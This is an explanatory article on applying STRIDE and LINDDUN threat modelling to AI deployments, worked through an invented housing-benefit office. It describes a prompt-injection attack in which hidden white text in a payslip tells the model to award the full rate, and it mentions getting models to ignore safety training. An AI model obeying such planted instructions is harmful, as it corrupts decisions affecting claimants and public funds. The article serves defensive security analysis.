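# Threat modelling a whole AI deployment with STRIDE and LINDDUN: software, people, law and hardware

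## STRIDE, LINDDUN and the parts of a deployed AI system

Threat modelling means working out, from a description of a system, what could go wrong with it and what to do about each possibility. The written result is a threat model. Engineers prefer to do this early, when a change means redrawing a diagram rather than rebuilding a product. Two of the best-known methods are STRIDE, which began at Microsoft in 1999 and covers security, and LINDDUN, which comes from the Belgian university KU Leuven and covers privacy. In both, the analyst draws the software as a set of connected parts and goes through the drawing with a fixed list of questions.

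Both methods were developed mainly for software, but an AI system in use is more than software. For example, a city office might use a language model (a program that generates text in reply to text) to draft housing-benefit decisions. The outcome depends on the model, the clerks who approve the drafts, the company that supplies the model, the law that governs the decisions and the hardware the model runs on. Together, these make up the deployment, and the office is the deployer.

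### Threat, vulnerability and risk

Shostack (2008), who ran Microsoft's threat modelling process at the time, observed in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that practitioners sometimes use "threat" to mean an attacker and sometimes an event. The event is the useful sense here. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, the memo that introduced STRIDE, defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on a system's resources. A vulnerability is the weakness that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit that weakness.

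One threat to a chat service is that it might expose one customer's conversations to another. The vulnerability might be that the service never checks who is asking for a stored conversation, and the attack would then be to change a number in a web address. Adding the check removes the vulnerability, but the threat stays on the list of threats for as long as the service stores conversations.

Risk combines the likelihood of a threat with the harm it would cause. Two chat services with the same design face the same threat, but the one that stores medical histories carries more risk than the one that stores recipes. Aarhus University's *The development process* therefore places threat modelling inside a wider risk assessment.

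The 1999 definition of a threat includes human error, because the words "or otherwise" cover accidents. One of the memo's examples is a user who deletes sensitive files by mistake.

### The diagram and its boundaries

The drawing is a data flow diagram, or DFD. Shostack defined its four types of element. An external entity is anything outside the designer's control, such as a person or another company's system. A process is running code. A data store is data at rest, in a file or a database, and a data flow is the movement of information between the other three. Microsoft chose this notation because it is easy to learn and because many attacks on software move through a system with the data.

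In a diagram of the chat service, a rectangle represents the customer, a circle represents the service and two parallel lines represent the store of past conversations. One arrow shows the question going from the customer to the service, and another shows the answer coming back. Two more arrows run between the service and the store, one for writing and one for reading. The three shapes and four arrows make seven elements. Microsoft's real diagrams, by Shostack's account, typically had between 10 and 150.

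A dotted line between the customer and the service then marks a trust boundary, a place where data or commands pass between parties with different rights. The service can read every stored conversation, while the customer should see only their own. In *Threat Modeling*, Microsoft's early public account of the method, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues called trust boundaries "perhaps the most subjective" part of the drawing.

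*Threat Models over Space and Time* (Das Chowdhury, Sameen and colleagues, 2023) shows how much that judgement matters. It reports tests of six encrypted messaging apps whose makers had added desktop versions. On a phone, the secret keys sat inside the boundary, on the assumption that the owner controls the phone. With the desktop versions of Signal, WhatsApp and Telegram, anyone with access to the computer, such as an abusive partner or an employer's administrator, could reach the keys without breaking the encryption. The boundary had moved because other people controlled the new machine, and a diagram of the code alone would hardly have revealed it.

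### STRIDE

Kohnfelder and Garg published their memo on 1 April 1999 in an internal Microsoft journal, and it stayed out of public view for more than a decade, as Shostack recalls in *20 Years of STRIDE*. They wrote it for the teams that built Windows, Office and the company's server products. STRIDE is an acronym for six categories of threat, each the violation of a property a secure system should have.

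Microsoft's teams at first brainstormed from a diagram, trying to think of a spoofing threat, then a tampering threat, and so on, for every part of it. Microsoft's September 2007 post *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* describes how the teams noticed that some categories make sense only for some types of element. For instance, nobody can elevate a data store's privileges, because it doesn't run at any privilege level. This led to per-element analysis, in which teams take each element in turn and consider only the threat categories that a fixed table assigns to its type. The meanings below follow the chart for developers in Shostack's *STRIDE chart* (2007).

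| Threat | Property violated | Meaning | External entity | Process | Data store | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Pretending to be someone or something else | X | X | | |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code | | X | X | X |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action | X | X | logs | |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Showing information to someone with no right to it | | X | X | X |
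| Denial of service | Availability | Stopping or slowing the service | | X | X | X |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining abilities without permission | | X | | |

The original sources differ on one cell of the table, repudiation threats to data stores. Hernan and colleagues listed none. The 2007 post added one because an attacker can flood a log with entries to hide what happened, and Shostack's 2008 paper limited it to stores that serve as logs. The table follows the 2008 paper.

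In the chat sketch, the analyst asks two questions about the customer, six about the service, three about the store and three about each of the four arrows. That makes 23, or 24 if the store also serves as a log. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 for a similarly small diagram and says that many of them will not matter, so the analyst has to decide which do.

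According to Shostack, the assignment of threats to elements derives from an unpublished analysis of security flaws and concentrates on the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates. He made "no claim of universal applicability" and suggested that other organisations might extend or replace it. A blank cell therefore means that Microsoft seldom had to patch that kind of problem, not that it cannot happen. The blanks for "external entity" matter most. The 2007 post explains that an external entity could be a human being, and that tampering with a human being, or denying service to one, does not "really make sense". This is a fair simplification for a team that ships an operating system, but in a deployment where a clerk's approval is the last safeguard, someone who misleads the clerk or overloads them with work is doing something very like tampering or denial of service.

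### LINDDUN

A service can keep every intruder out and still harm the people whose data it holds, by collecting too much or by using the data in ways they never expected. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) says that authorised processing can endanger people's rights, as breaches can. STRIDE's one confidentiality category covers breaches but not the harm from authorised processing.

Researchers at KU Leuven built LINDDUN for that remainder. It borrows STRIDE's diagram and most of its steps. The timeline in the Eclipse Foundation's *models4LINDDUN* (2023) runs from 2011 to a renewed version, which changed several of the threat names. For example, Linkability became Linking, and Unawareness became Unawareness and Unintervenability. The table uses the current names, as listed in *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026). The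 crosses come from the element table in *Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation* (Sion, Wuyts and colleagues, 2018), also from KU Leuven. The data subject is the person the data are about, who need not be a user of the system.

| Threat | Meaning | External entity | Process | Data store | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking | Connecting data or actions with each other or with a person, even without a name | X | X | X | X |
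| Identifying | Learning who the data subject is | X | X | X | X |
| Non-repudiation | Being able to pin a claim or an action on the data subject | | X | X | X |
| Detecting | Inferring a person's involvement from observation, without reading the contents | | X | X | X |
| Data Disclosure | Collecting, storing, processing or sharing more personal data than necessary | | X | X | X |
| Unawareness and Unintervenability | Leaving data subjects uninformed about the use of their data, or unable to influence it | X | | | |
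| Non-compliance | Handling data against law, regulation or policy | | X | X | X |

Data Disclosure has changed in meaning as well as name. In 2018 it meant that an adversary learns the content of someone's data. *Privacy threat modeling* (Wuyts, 2023) describes it as unnecessary use of data: too many types, or too much volume, processing or exposure. A deployer can therefore create this threat without any adversary, and an analyst who works from an older copy of the checklist will miss it.

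Non-repudiation is a property to protect in STRIDE, where the threat is repudiation, but it is itself a threat in LINDDUN. Kohnfelder and Garg had in mind a user who does something illegal and leaves no trace, when the organisation that runs the system wants proof. LINDDUN is concerned with the data subject, who may have good reason to want no proof, such as an employee who reports a manager's fraud or someone who asks a chat service about an embarrassing illness. A log that gives the organisation proof can also expose these people. MDN's *Threat modeling frameworks and tools*, a guide for web developers, includes sample questions about whether users can act without creating permanent records and whether logs are kept longer than needed.

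Neither STRIDE nor LINDDUN has a rule for settling the conflict between keeping records and protecting privacy. The analyst has to decide, for each kind of action, who must answer to whom. For example, a deployer can reasonably record which clerk approved a decision and keep that record for years, but delete the public's casual questions within days. A team that uses only STRIDE will tend to log everything and consider the problem solved.

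### Element by element, or flow by flow

With both tables, the analyst examines one element at a time. In per-interaction analysis, the analyst instead takes a source, a flow and a destination together and asks what could go wrong at each. Sion and colleagues argued for this approach because examining elements separately can both miss threats and produce false or duplicate ones. An analyst who looks at a database in isolation may see that its answers identify the people in it but overlook that the queries reveal who is asking. The same analyst may spend time on a detection threat at a store that never sends anything out, where no such threat exists, or record one threat three times, at the sender, the flow and the receiver.

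Analysing by interaction requires a larger table. NIST's *Question 2*, a chapter of the US standards agency's work on privacy threats to genomic data, includes an interaction table for LINDDUN. Applied to the four arrows of the chat sketch, it yields 71 questions, compared with 39 from the element table. The analyst changes context four times instead of seven, but answers more questions each time. Sion and colleagues acknowledged reports that the approach turns up more threats, although its inventors had hoped for fewer. Their own case for it was qualitative, so it is still unclear whether the approach saves effort overall. For a small team with little training, the element table is the easier place to start.

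In the first interaction of NIST's worked example, a receiving clerk hands a biological sample to a laboratory technician, and NIST treats both employees as processes. Shostack's definitions would make them external entities. The STRIDE table lists two questions for an external entity and six for a process, so the shape an analyst draws for an employee determines whether anyone asks how that employee's instructions could be altered. Shostack described modelling people as an open problem and blamed the failure to do it for phishing.

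### Four layers of a deployment

It helps to sort the parts of a deployment into four layers. The software layer contains the model and the programs, data stores and connections around it. In a prompt injection attack on this layer, someone might upload a document with a hidden sentence that the model follows as an instruction. The people layer contains staff, users and data subjects, and a typical failure is an operator approving a wrong draft without reading it at the end of a shift. Vendors and law form a separate layer because outsiders can change what the system does without touching the deployer's code. For example, a court might order the model's vendor to keep conversations that the deployer has promised to delete. In the hardware layer, another customer running a program on the same processor could infer something about the model's work from its timing, which engineers call a side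 channel.

Kohnfelder and Garg, who invented STRIDE, knew that its six categories did not cover all of this. Under the heading "Beyond the basic threats", they listed problems that software cannot completely address, including administrators who misuse their powers or turn rogue, trusted vendors whose products send user data back to the vendor, and physical security. They asked every product team to state whether it had dealt with these. But none of these problems has a letter in the acronym, so the tables, which follow the acronym, leave them out.

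*TRACE* (Beyer, 2026) attributes the shortfall to three assumptions that STRIDE, LINDDUN and most of their relatives share: that a system has an inside and an outside, that one organisation owns it, and that an authorised action is safe. A deployment that rents its model from a vendor violates the first two, and an operator who approves a wrong draft with full permission violates the third. The paper proposes a rival method without validating it empirically, so its diagnosis is an experienced practitioner's argument rather than a measured result.

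Defenders of the older frameworks can reasonably reply that an analyst is free to draw the clerk, the vendor and the server on the diagram and ask the usual questions about them. A new technology also does not always need a new framework. When Liao and colleagues adapted LINDDUN to generative AI, they added 100 examples and changed only three of the seven threat types. On this view, analysts lack knowledge, which better examples will supply.

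That reply works when a shape or an example is missing. It works less well when the table omits threats that apply, as it does for people, and it may not work at all when every part is sound but the combination fails. Hernan and colleagues conceded that threats frequently appear only when systems are joined into larger ones. Others have responded with extensions, including a 2020 method for contact-tracing apps that was presented with the argument that such frameworks fall short on people, law and hardware. How many threats do analysts miss when they examine a deployment component by component, and how many of those do the known extensions catch?

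## Deciding what to draw

The questions in the STRIDE and LINDDUN tables apply only to what is on the diagram, so they miss any part the analyst doesn't draw, however dangerous it is. The analyst therefore has to choose the scope before using any checklist. A workable order is to state the purpose and the harms that matter, list the parties, draw the software, mark the trust boundaries, and write down what the drawing leaves out and why.

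Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 practitioners from seven large organisations and reported that scoping is crucial. Scoping is harder when a team starts too early, with only a vague idea of what it is analysing, or too late, when the system is too large to get through. If an organisation buys its AI, a good time to start is before it signs the contract. Interviewees mentioned one case in which threat modelling during procurement later prevented a ransomware attack.

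### Purpose, harms and parties

The threat model's purpose is to inform a decision, such as what to demand from the vendor when an office is choosing an AI model, or what to fix first when it already runs one.

The harms should describe what could happen to people. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) bases its analysis of a healthcare assistant on three: interference with medical procedures, leaks of patient records, and loss of access to the service. Starting from harms like these helps the analyst judge which parts belong on the drawing. All three are attacker goals, but a deployer should word its harms to include honest mistakes too. For example, "a patient receives the wrong dose" covers both an attacker altering the dose and the model getting it wrong by itself.

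The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web standards consortium W3C, provides three questions for listing the parties: which components each group interacts with, how the technology should benefit them, and how it could harm them. The guide applies the same questions to people who never use the technology. It puts this step after the first drawing, but listing the parties first is probably safer for a deployment, because a team that has already drawn the software will be tempted to count only the people connected to it by an arrow.

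### An invented benefits office

Suppose a city office handles housing benefit, which helps tenants on low incomes with their rent. The office has not yet signed a contract for its language model and wants to know which safeguards it needs. It names four harms: an eligible tenant loses the benefit, an ineligible one receives it, private details reach someone with no right to them, and a delay leaves the rent unpaid.

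The parties are the claimant, the caseworker who approves decisions, the claimant's household and landlord, the office's IT administrators, the vendor and its suppliers, the tribunal that hears appeals, and the data protection authority. Only the claimant and the caseworker appear on the drawing, as external entities.

The drawing has five processes. A web portal takes in claims and shows decisions. A document reader turns uploaded payslips and tenancy agreements into text. A retrieval service finds the passages relevant to a claim and combines them with facts from the case file into a prompt for the model. The vendor-hosted model drafts a decision, and a letter generator formats it as a letter. The drawing also has three data stores: the case file, an index of the documents' text, and a log of prompts and outputs.

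Twelve flows connect these parts in the invented example:

| From | To | What moves | Crosses a trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Web portal | Answers and documents | Yes |
| Web portal | Claimant | Questions and the final letter | Yes |
| Web portal | Case file | The claimant's answers, the caseworker's decision | No |
| Web portal | Document reader | Documents | No |
| Document reader | Document index | Text of the documents | No |
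| Case file | Retrieval service | Facts of the claim | No |
| Document index | Retrieval service | Relevant passages | No |
| Retrieval service | Model | The prompt | Yes |
| Model | Letter generator | Draft decision | Yes |
| Model | Log | Copy of the prompt and output | Yes |
| Letter generator | Caseworker | Draft letter | Yes |
| Caseworker | Web portal | Approval or corrections | Yes |

That makes 22 elements. The office doesn't control the model and could have drawn it as an external entity, but drew it as a process so that the full set of STRIDE questions would apply.

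A good way to check the drawing is to follow one claim through it. A tenant uploads a payslip, the reader extracts the text, the retrieval service puts part of it into a prompt, and the caseworker eventually receives a letter. But the diagram has no arrow carrying the payslip or the case file to the caseworker. Either caseworkers have another way to see the evidence and the analyst forgot to draw it, or they approve letters without seeing it. The W3C guide's rule of thumb is that a diagram is probably missing something if the team has to explain important behaviour that it doesn't show.

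### Trust boundaries

The guide also recommends drawing the flows before the trust boundaries. The invented office has three boundaries: one between the claimant and the portal, one around the vendor's model, and one between the caseworker and the software. The log is on the office's side. Seven of the twelve flows cross a boundary.

A team has to agree on what its dotted lines mean. Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020), in *Security Threat Modeling*, identified three interpretations: a change in privilege, an assumption about what an attacker can reach, and a difference in where the software runs. These interpretations can lead to different diagrams. If the invented office moved the model onto its own servers, a line marking location would disappear, but the model would still read text from strangers.

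In *Threat Model Thursday*, a reply on his blog, Shostack suggested a fourth meaning, that a boundary uses some control to separate parties. This gives the team a useful test, since someone should be able to name the control at each boundary. In the invented office, a login separates the claimant from the portal. At the boundary around the model, the team would have trouble naming anything that checks the instructions in the text.

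Boundaries also affect how much work follows. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a study of a healthcare assistant, marks eight boundaries, treats every flow across one as a possible attack path and assumes that flows inside one are secure. Applied to the invented office, that rule would leave five flows unexamined, all of which can carry text the claimant wrote. A hidden instruction in an uploaded document would pass from the portal to the reader, the index and the retrieval service before it reached a flow that anyone had examined. An analyst who wants to use this rule needs to draw more boundaries, including one around the part of the office's software that handles outsiders' documents.

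### Recording what the drawing leaves out

Every drawing omits something, and analysts often don't explain why. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examines 640 assumptions that 91 master's students and five experts wrote down while analysing the same system, which delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Of the students' assumptions, 58% excluded threats, as did 74% of the experts'. For example, the assumption "Encryption keys are stored safely" excludes every threat that begins with a stolen key. Most assumptions in both groups stated a condition without saying how it affected the threats. The experts supplied only 38 assumptions, too few for a statistical comparison, but there is no sign in the figures that experienced analysts explain their assumptions more often.

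If a condition stops holding, for example because someone moves the keys to a less secure place, nobody can tell which threats have returned. Van Landuyt and Joosen describe a template by Shostack with fields for the impact if an assumption is wrong and for who will follow it up. For the invented office, an entry might read: "We leave out the vendor's internal systems because the contract will require the vendor to delete prompts within 30 days. If it keeps them longer, claimants' payslips will remain outside our control. The contract manager will ask for proof of deletion every year."

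The office would also list the servers and the payment system, which another department runs. Ordinary data flow diagrams have no symbol for hardware. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) addresses this gap for connected devices.

The W3C guide states that putting something out of scope is not a response to a threat. The vendor might still lose the payslips, and the entry only ensures that someone at the office knows nobody has looked into that risk.

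### Starting narrow or starting wide

Some practitioners would say it is a mistake to begin an analysis with landlords and tribunals. *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* (2020), on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, advises teams to concentrate at first on technical threats, such as missing encryption. Broad threats, such as disillusioned employees or human error, mainly help teams decide which technical threats to tackle first. The reasoning is that developers can be certain about their system's structure and data flows, whereas threats from the wider world are varied and unpredictable.

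The guide also tells teams to analyse the thinnest possible slice of the system, "little and often". Its worked example covers a single page where an online grocer's customers check their details. The consultant who wrote it has watched teams try comprehensive methods and run out of time and patience before they found any real threats. That is one person's experience, but the Dutch interviewees told Verreydt and colleagues similar things. They said teams lose interest when sessions drag on, and one complained that analysis time climbs steeply with the number of flows.

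A narrow scope can also make the results easier to verify. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) presents a framework that covers the model's files and a limited set of tests on the running model, but not the tools, document stores or agents around it. The paper defends this narrow scope as more tractable but concedes that it "under-approximates end-to-end risk".

A team that draws only the software limits which threats it can find, so there is a case for a wider scope. W3C's editors argue that representing only a system's technical components often misses critical threats from human error and malfeasance. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) accordingly counts human operators as part of a language-model system, along with its memory, document retrieval and monitoring.

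In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three threat modelling methods designed for AI to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The system had 10 processes, seven data stores, 27 data flows and two external entities. Two of the three methods found prompt injection. None had catalogue entries or symbols for the supply chain behind a third-party model, and none found threats from giving the model too much freedom to act. Seven of the company's developers read a report on the results and gave all three methods their lowest marks for finding socio-technical threats.

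The researchers blame the methods' catalogues and notation. But they limited their analysis to four processes that use AI and the flows around them, so they might have found more with a wider scope. The two explanations are hard to separate with only one system and one team of analysts.

The developers' guide is right that a team can digest only so much in one sitting, but someone also has to look at the whole system, as the guide's critics say. A team can do both by examining the whole system once, briefly, and then examining small parts of it in many later sessions. The developers' guide includes "a high level overview of a system" among the scopes that have worked well, and the W3C guide recommends splitting an overcrowded diagram into an overview and more detailed drawings.

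Without the overview, a team can miss threats that span more than one slice. Suppose one session at the invented office covers uploads, from the portal to the index, and another covers letters, from the retrieval service to the caseworker. In the first, a document with a hidden instruction looks harmless because the index only stores it. In the second, the passages look trustworthy because they come from the office's own index. The team can reach a reasonable conclusion about each slice and still miss the attack.

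### Whether a data flow diagram is enough

Even a drawing with a wide scope uses only four shapes and a dotted line. Sion and colleagues say the notation is quick to learn, isn't tied to any technology, and lets an analyst break a process into smaller ones when more detail is needed. But they argue that it cannot express much of what a security analysis depends on. Besides the ambiguous boundaries, they criticise how it represents data, underlying layers and where software runs.

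The weakness with data matters most for language models. Data appear only as labels on arrows, and nothing distinguishes text that the recipient processes as information from text that it executes as instructions. Sion and colleagues illustrate this with SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs an attacker's text as a command. Prompt injection has the same form. In the invented office, the arrow from the index to the retrieval service looks the same whether the passages contain a tenant's wages or an instruction to approve the claim.

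The other two weaknesses affect the vendor's part of the drawing. A flow can be labelled as encrypted without any indication of what provides the encryption, so the analyst may overlook that it depends on another company's service. The drawing also doesn't show whether the model shares a machine with the vendor's other customers.

Sion and colleagues propose a richer language for threat modelling, though they acknowledge that it would be harder to learn. Shostack objected to the word "enough" in their subtitle, because different organisations need different things from a diagram. Faily and Scandariato (2020), in *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for Security Analysis*, instead leave the simple diagram unchanged and read it alongside separate models of users and requirements. In a pilot study, this approach identified tainted data flows, the kind of problem that the claimant's documents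 pose.

Experiments suggest that diagrams help with some parts of security analysis. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) gave 24 master's students the source code for two similar applications, but a diagram for only one, and asked them questions about both. The students scored an average of 6.75 out of 9 with the diagram and 4.79 without it, an improvement of 41%. The gain was greatest when they had to name the services that one component connects to, a task on which the average score doubled. The diagram did not make them better at pointing to the code that proved their answers.

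These diagrams carried notes about encryption, authorisation and other security features, so the result supports annotated diagrams more than bare ones. The questions were also about how the software worked, not what could go wrong with it. Schneider and colleagues observed that a diagram cannot explicitly show that a protection is missing, and they considered this the hardest problem to solve.

In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students in two countries a task closer to the analyst's real one, separating real threats from fabricated ones. When students also had a sequence diagram, which shows messages in the order that components exchange them, the data flow diagram made no significant difference to their performance, although they thought it was useful. A team that already has good drawings of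 another kind may therefore gain little from redrawing them as data flow diagrams. Verreydt and colleagues found that one organisation, which runs industrial equipment, worked mainly from a map of its network.

None of this research measures how well any notation captures staff, vendors or legal duties. For a deployment, the evidence favours keeping the simple diagram because people understand it, and attaching the list of parties, notes on where each piece of data comes from, and the record of exclusions. Van Landuyt and Joosen also argue that the diagram needs explicit models of attackers and trust alongside it.

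### Common mistakes and their signs

Drawing the vendor as a single box is perhaps the most tempting mistake. *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025), based on interviews with 26 practitioners, reports that teams which rely heavily on cloud providers limit their threat modelling to checking whether the provider's security features are sufficient. These teams inherit the provider's threats but leave the provider to handle them. One manager trusted such services to follow best practice, but added, "at least that's what I hope".

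A team can recognise this mistake when none of its members can say what the box stores, who can see inside it or who can change it. The invented office's drawing has the same fault, since one circle stands for everything the vendor does. A better version would show the vendor's logs, the staff who can read them and how new versions of the model arrive. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* gives model management and data logging their own zones, which is a reasonable place to start. Some vendors will not supply the details, and Verreydt's interviewees complained that third parties' security documentation varies in quality. Unanswered questions belong in the record of exclusions, each with the name of someone who will pursue it.

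Teams also forget to draw logs and telemetry (the usage and error data that software sends back to its maker), because these play no part in the service that users see. In the 2025 interviews, 18 of the 26 practitioners named authentication as a security feature and only eight named logging. One sign of a missing log is that the team can look up what the model wrote last week, but no store on the drawing holds it. Another sign that something is missing is a store with an arrow going in and none coming out, like the log in the invented office, because somebody will read that log, if only to investigate complaints. The log also contains whatever the prompts contain, including passages from tenants' payslips, so it is in effect a second case file, possibly with different readers.

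The hardest omission to notice is a person who is affected by a decision but never uses the system. *AI Security Map* (2025) argues that AI security now concerns "even non-users", but they are easy to leave out because an external entity needs a flow to connect it to the rest of the drawing. A name that is in the list of harms or parties but not on the drawing is a sign of this omission. In the invented office, a claimant might upload a partner's payslip to prove the household's income. The partner has no account, but their wages end up in the index, the prompt and the log. The analyst can write "includes partners' wages" beside each of these and ask how the partner would correct a mistake. The present drawing shows no way to do this, because no arrow starts with the partner.

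## Finding security threats with STRIDE

With the drawing of the invented benefits office finished, the analyst can go through it with the STRIDE table. Each element gets the questions for its type:

| Elements | Number | Questions for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entities | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Processes | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Data flows | 12 | 3 | 36 |
| Data stores | 3 | 3, plus one for the log | 10 |
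| All elements | 22 | | 80 |

Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service account for 60 of the 80 questions, because they apply to every process, flow and store. Only four questions concern people. The analyst asks whether someone could impersonate the claimant or the caseworker, and whether either could deny what they did.

The office drew the model as a process so that all six STRIDE questions would apply to it. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) made the same choice after considering a data store, which would have left out the questions about spoofing and elevation of privilege. Its diagram had five entities, seven processes, four stores and 33 flows, which makes more than 160 questions by the same table.

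Nobody can give 80 questions equal attention. Hernan and colleagues suggest spending more time on a flow that crosses the internet than on one inside a trust boundary, but not skipping the second, because the boundary may be in the wrong place. They also recommend using lists of known attacks, because "could someone tamper with this flow?" is too vague to suggest much by itself. For their example of a sales-reporting system, one such list includes the question of whether a flow has any protection against replay (sending a valid message again). This question exposed a threat missing from the earlier analysis, that a salesperson could submit the same figures twice to win a trip to Hawaii. In the invented office, it also raises the issue of whether a caseworker's approval still counts if the claimant edits the claim afterwards.

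### One finding for each category

Spoofing a claimant takes no technical skill. A tenant's former partner who still knows the password could log in to the invented office's portal and report that the tenant has moved out. The office would then stop the benefit. Asking for a code from the tenant's phone at each login would make this harder.

Tampering with the document index would change what the model reads. An administrator with a grudge could change a monthly wage from 900 to 1,900. The document reader could make the same change by misreading a smudged digit, which also belongs on the list because a threat need not be malicious. Asking about tampering also reveals a gap in the drawing: it has no store for the original uploads, so nobody could compare the index with the payslip.

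Suppose a tenant appeals and the caseworker denies having approved the letter. This is repudiation, whether the caseworker is lying or doesn't remember. A handout from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, draws on Shostack's 2014 textbook in explaining that repudiation can be honest or false and that designers should ask what evidence they have. The invented office logs the model's prompts and outputs, but the approval goes to the portal and then to the case file. The office could prove what the model wrote, but perhaps not which version the caseworker approved.

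Information can be disclosed without an intruder. The retrieval service searches for passages relevant to a claim, and it might retrieve a neighbour's tenancy agreement because the landlord and street are the same. The neighbour's rent would then enter the prompt and could end up in the letter. Applying LINDDUN reveals more threats of this kind.

Someone could cause a denial of service just by uploading thousand-page scans. While the document reader and the model process the scans, other claims wait and tenants miss their rent. A page limit would prevent the worst delays.

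Elevation of privilege could come from an ordinary programming mistake. If the portal checks that a user has logged in but not that the user is a member of staff, a claimant who finds the address of the approval page can approve their own claim.

### A hidden instruction in a payslip

Prompt injection could give a claimant much the same result without that mistake in the portal. Suppose the claimant adds a line of white text to a payslip, stating that the office has already verified the income and that the draft should award the full rate. A person sees nothing unusual on the page, but the document reader extracts the line with the rest of the text. If the line reaches the prompt and the model follows it, the caseworker receives a normal-looking letter that awards too much.

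Elevation of privilege best describes the effect of this attack, because the claimant gains influence over a decision that belongs to the caseworker. The usual defence is to check permissions, but the model has permission to draft an approval. The analyst could also file the attack under tampering, since the claimant doctored a document. However, the office invited the upload and the document reached the model exactly as the claimant sent it, so nobody changed data in the office's system without permission. Spoofing is also possible, because the hidden line is written as if it came from the office, but the claimant logged in under their own name, so a login check would not stop them.

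Published analyses disagree as well. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs AI agents, classifies untrusted text that reaches the prompt as tampering. It then has to split tampering into two categories, because filtering the text that enters the prompt does not control what the model later sends out. In *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems*, an article from the security company Sophos, the table lists prompt injection under spoofing and tampering, while the text lists it under spoofing and information disclosure.

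David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the cause of this confusion in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A language model only predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. The developer's instructions and the stranger's document arrive as one sequence, and nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between them. David C warns against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, although the two look alike on a diagram. A developer can write a database query so that the database never runs a user's text as a command, but language models have no equivalent, and he thinks there may never be one.

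He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. This describes the payslip attack better than any of the six STRIDE categories, and it leads to a different defence of limiting what the model can do after it has read a stranger's text. In the invented office, ordinary code could calculate the award from figures that the caseworker has confirmed, and the model could just explain the result, so a hidden line might spoil the explanation but couldn't change the amount.

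Once a threat is on the list, Hernan and colleagues are mostly right to advise readers not to get "too hung up over the terminology", but the category still matters because it suggests a control. A team that files the payslip under tampering might have the portal sign each upload and check the signature before the model reads it. This check would miss the hidden line, which was already in the file when the portal signed it.

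A bigger problem is that an analyst who has never heard of prompt injection could answer all 80 questions and still not find it. Nagaraja and Bahsi later extended their healthcare analysis with attack trees, which show what has to happen before each step of an attack. In one tree, the attacker must gain control of the channel that carries prompts before injecting anything, either as a malicious user or by intercepting messages. The invented office gives that control to anyone who applies for housing benefit, so stronger logins would barely slow this attack.

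### Adapting STRIDE to AI

Researchers have tried to close such gaps by redefining the security properties that STRIDE's six threats violate, giving the letters new meanings, or adding a letter. Shostack instead wrote a separate list for language models.

Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, extended STRIDE-AI, a method they had introduced the year before. The method starts from assets, such as training data or a trained model, instead of elements of a diagram. For each asset, a team asks what it should do and how it could fail, a technique known as failure mode and effects analysis. The team then matches each failure to a security property, and so to a STRIDE threat. The analysis therefore includes the period before deployment, when someone might corrupt the training data.

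Mauri and Damiani also rewrote the six properties for machine learning. Their definition of confidentiality, the most precise of the six, compares a training set *f* with a second set, *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}, in which a random entry *r* replaces one real entry *e*. The training set is confidential if watching a model trained on *f* reveals no more about *e* than watching a model trained on the second set. If the vendor in the invented office trained its model on the office's prompts, this would be the standard for deciding whether a claimant's payslip could leak through the model.

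The other definitions fit the hidden instruction no better than the originals did. Authorisation means that only authorised parties can present inputs to the model, and integrity means that unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to its information. The claimant is authorised to submit a payslip, so the hidden instruction violates neither. Authenticity means that the model verifiably produced the output, which it did. These gaps are a reason not to rely on this version of STRIDE-AI for a language model today, though they are hardly a fair criticism of a paper from September 2022, since the term "prompt injection" dates from the same year.

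Mauri and Damiani demonstrated the method on a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. Sensor cards at the stations sign their readings, so the analyst could rule out an attacker inserting false ones. But the operator adds the training labels later, on its own platform, so the signatures don't protect them from tampering. The analysis would help an engineer, but it covers only one system and doesn't compare the method with ordinary STRIDE. Their list of assets includes people, as "actors", but the failure tables cover only data, models and technical artefacts such as hardware designs.

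A different method with the same name came out in May 2026. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps the six letters but gives each a meaning specific to AI. Spoofing becomes the impersonation of a model, as when a fake service offers free access to a well-known one and records what users type. Tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models. Elevation of privilege becomes getting a model to ignore its safety training, and this category includes prompt injection.

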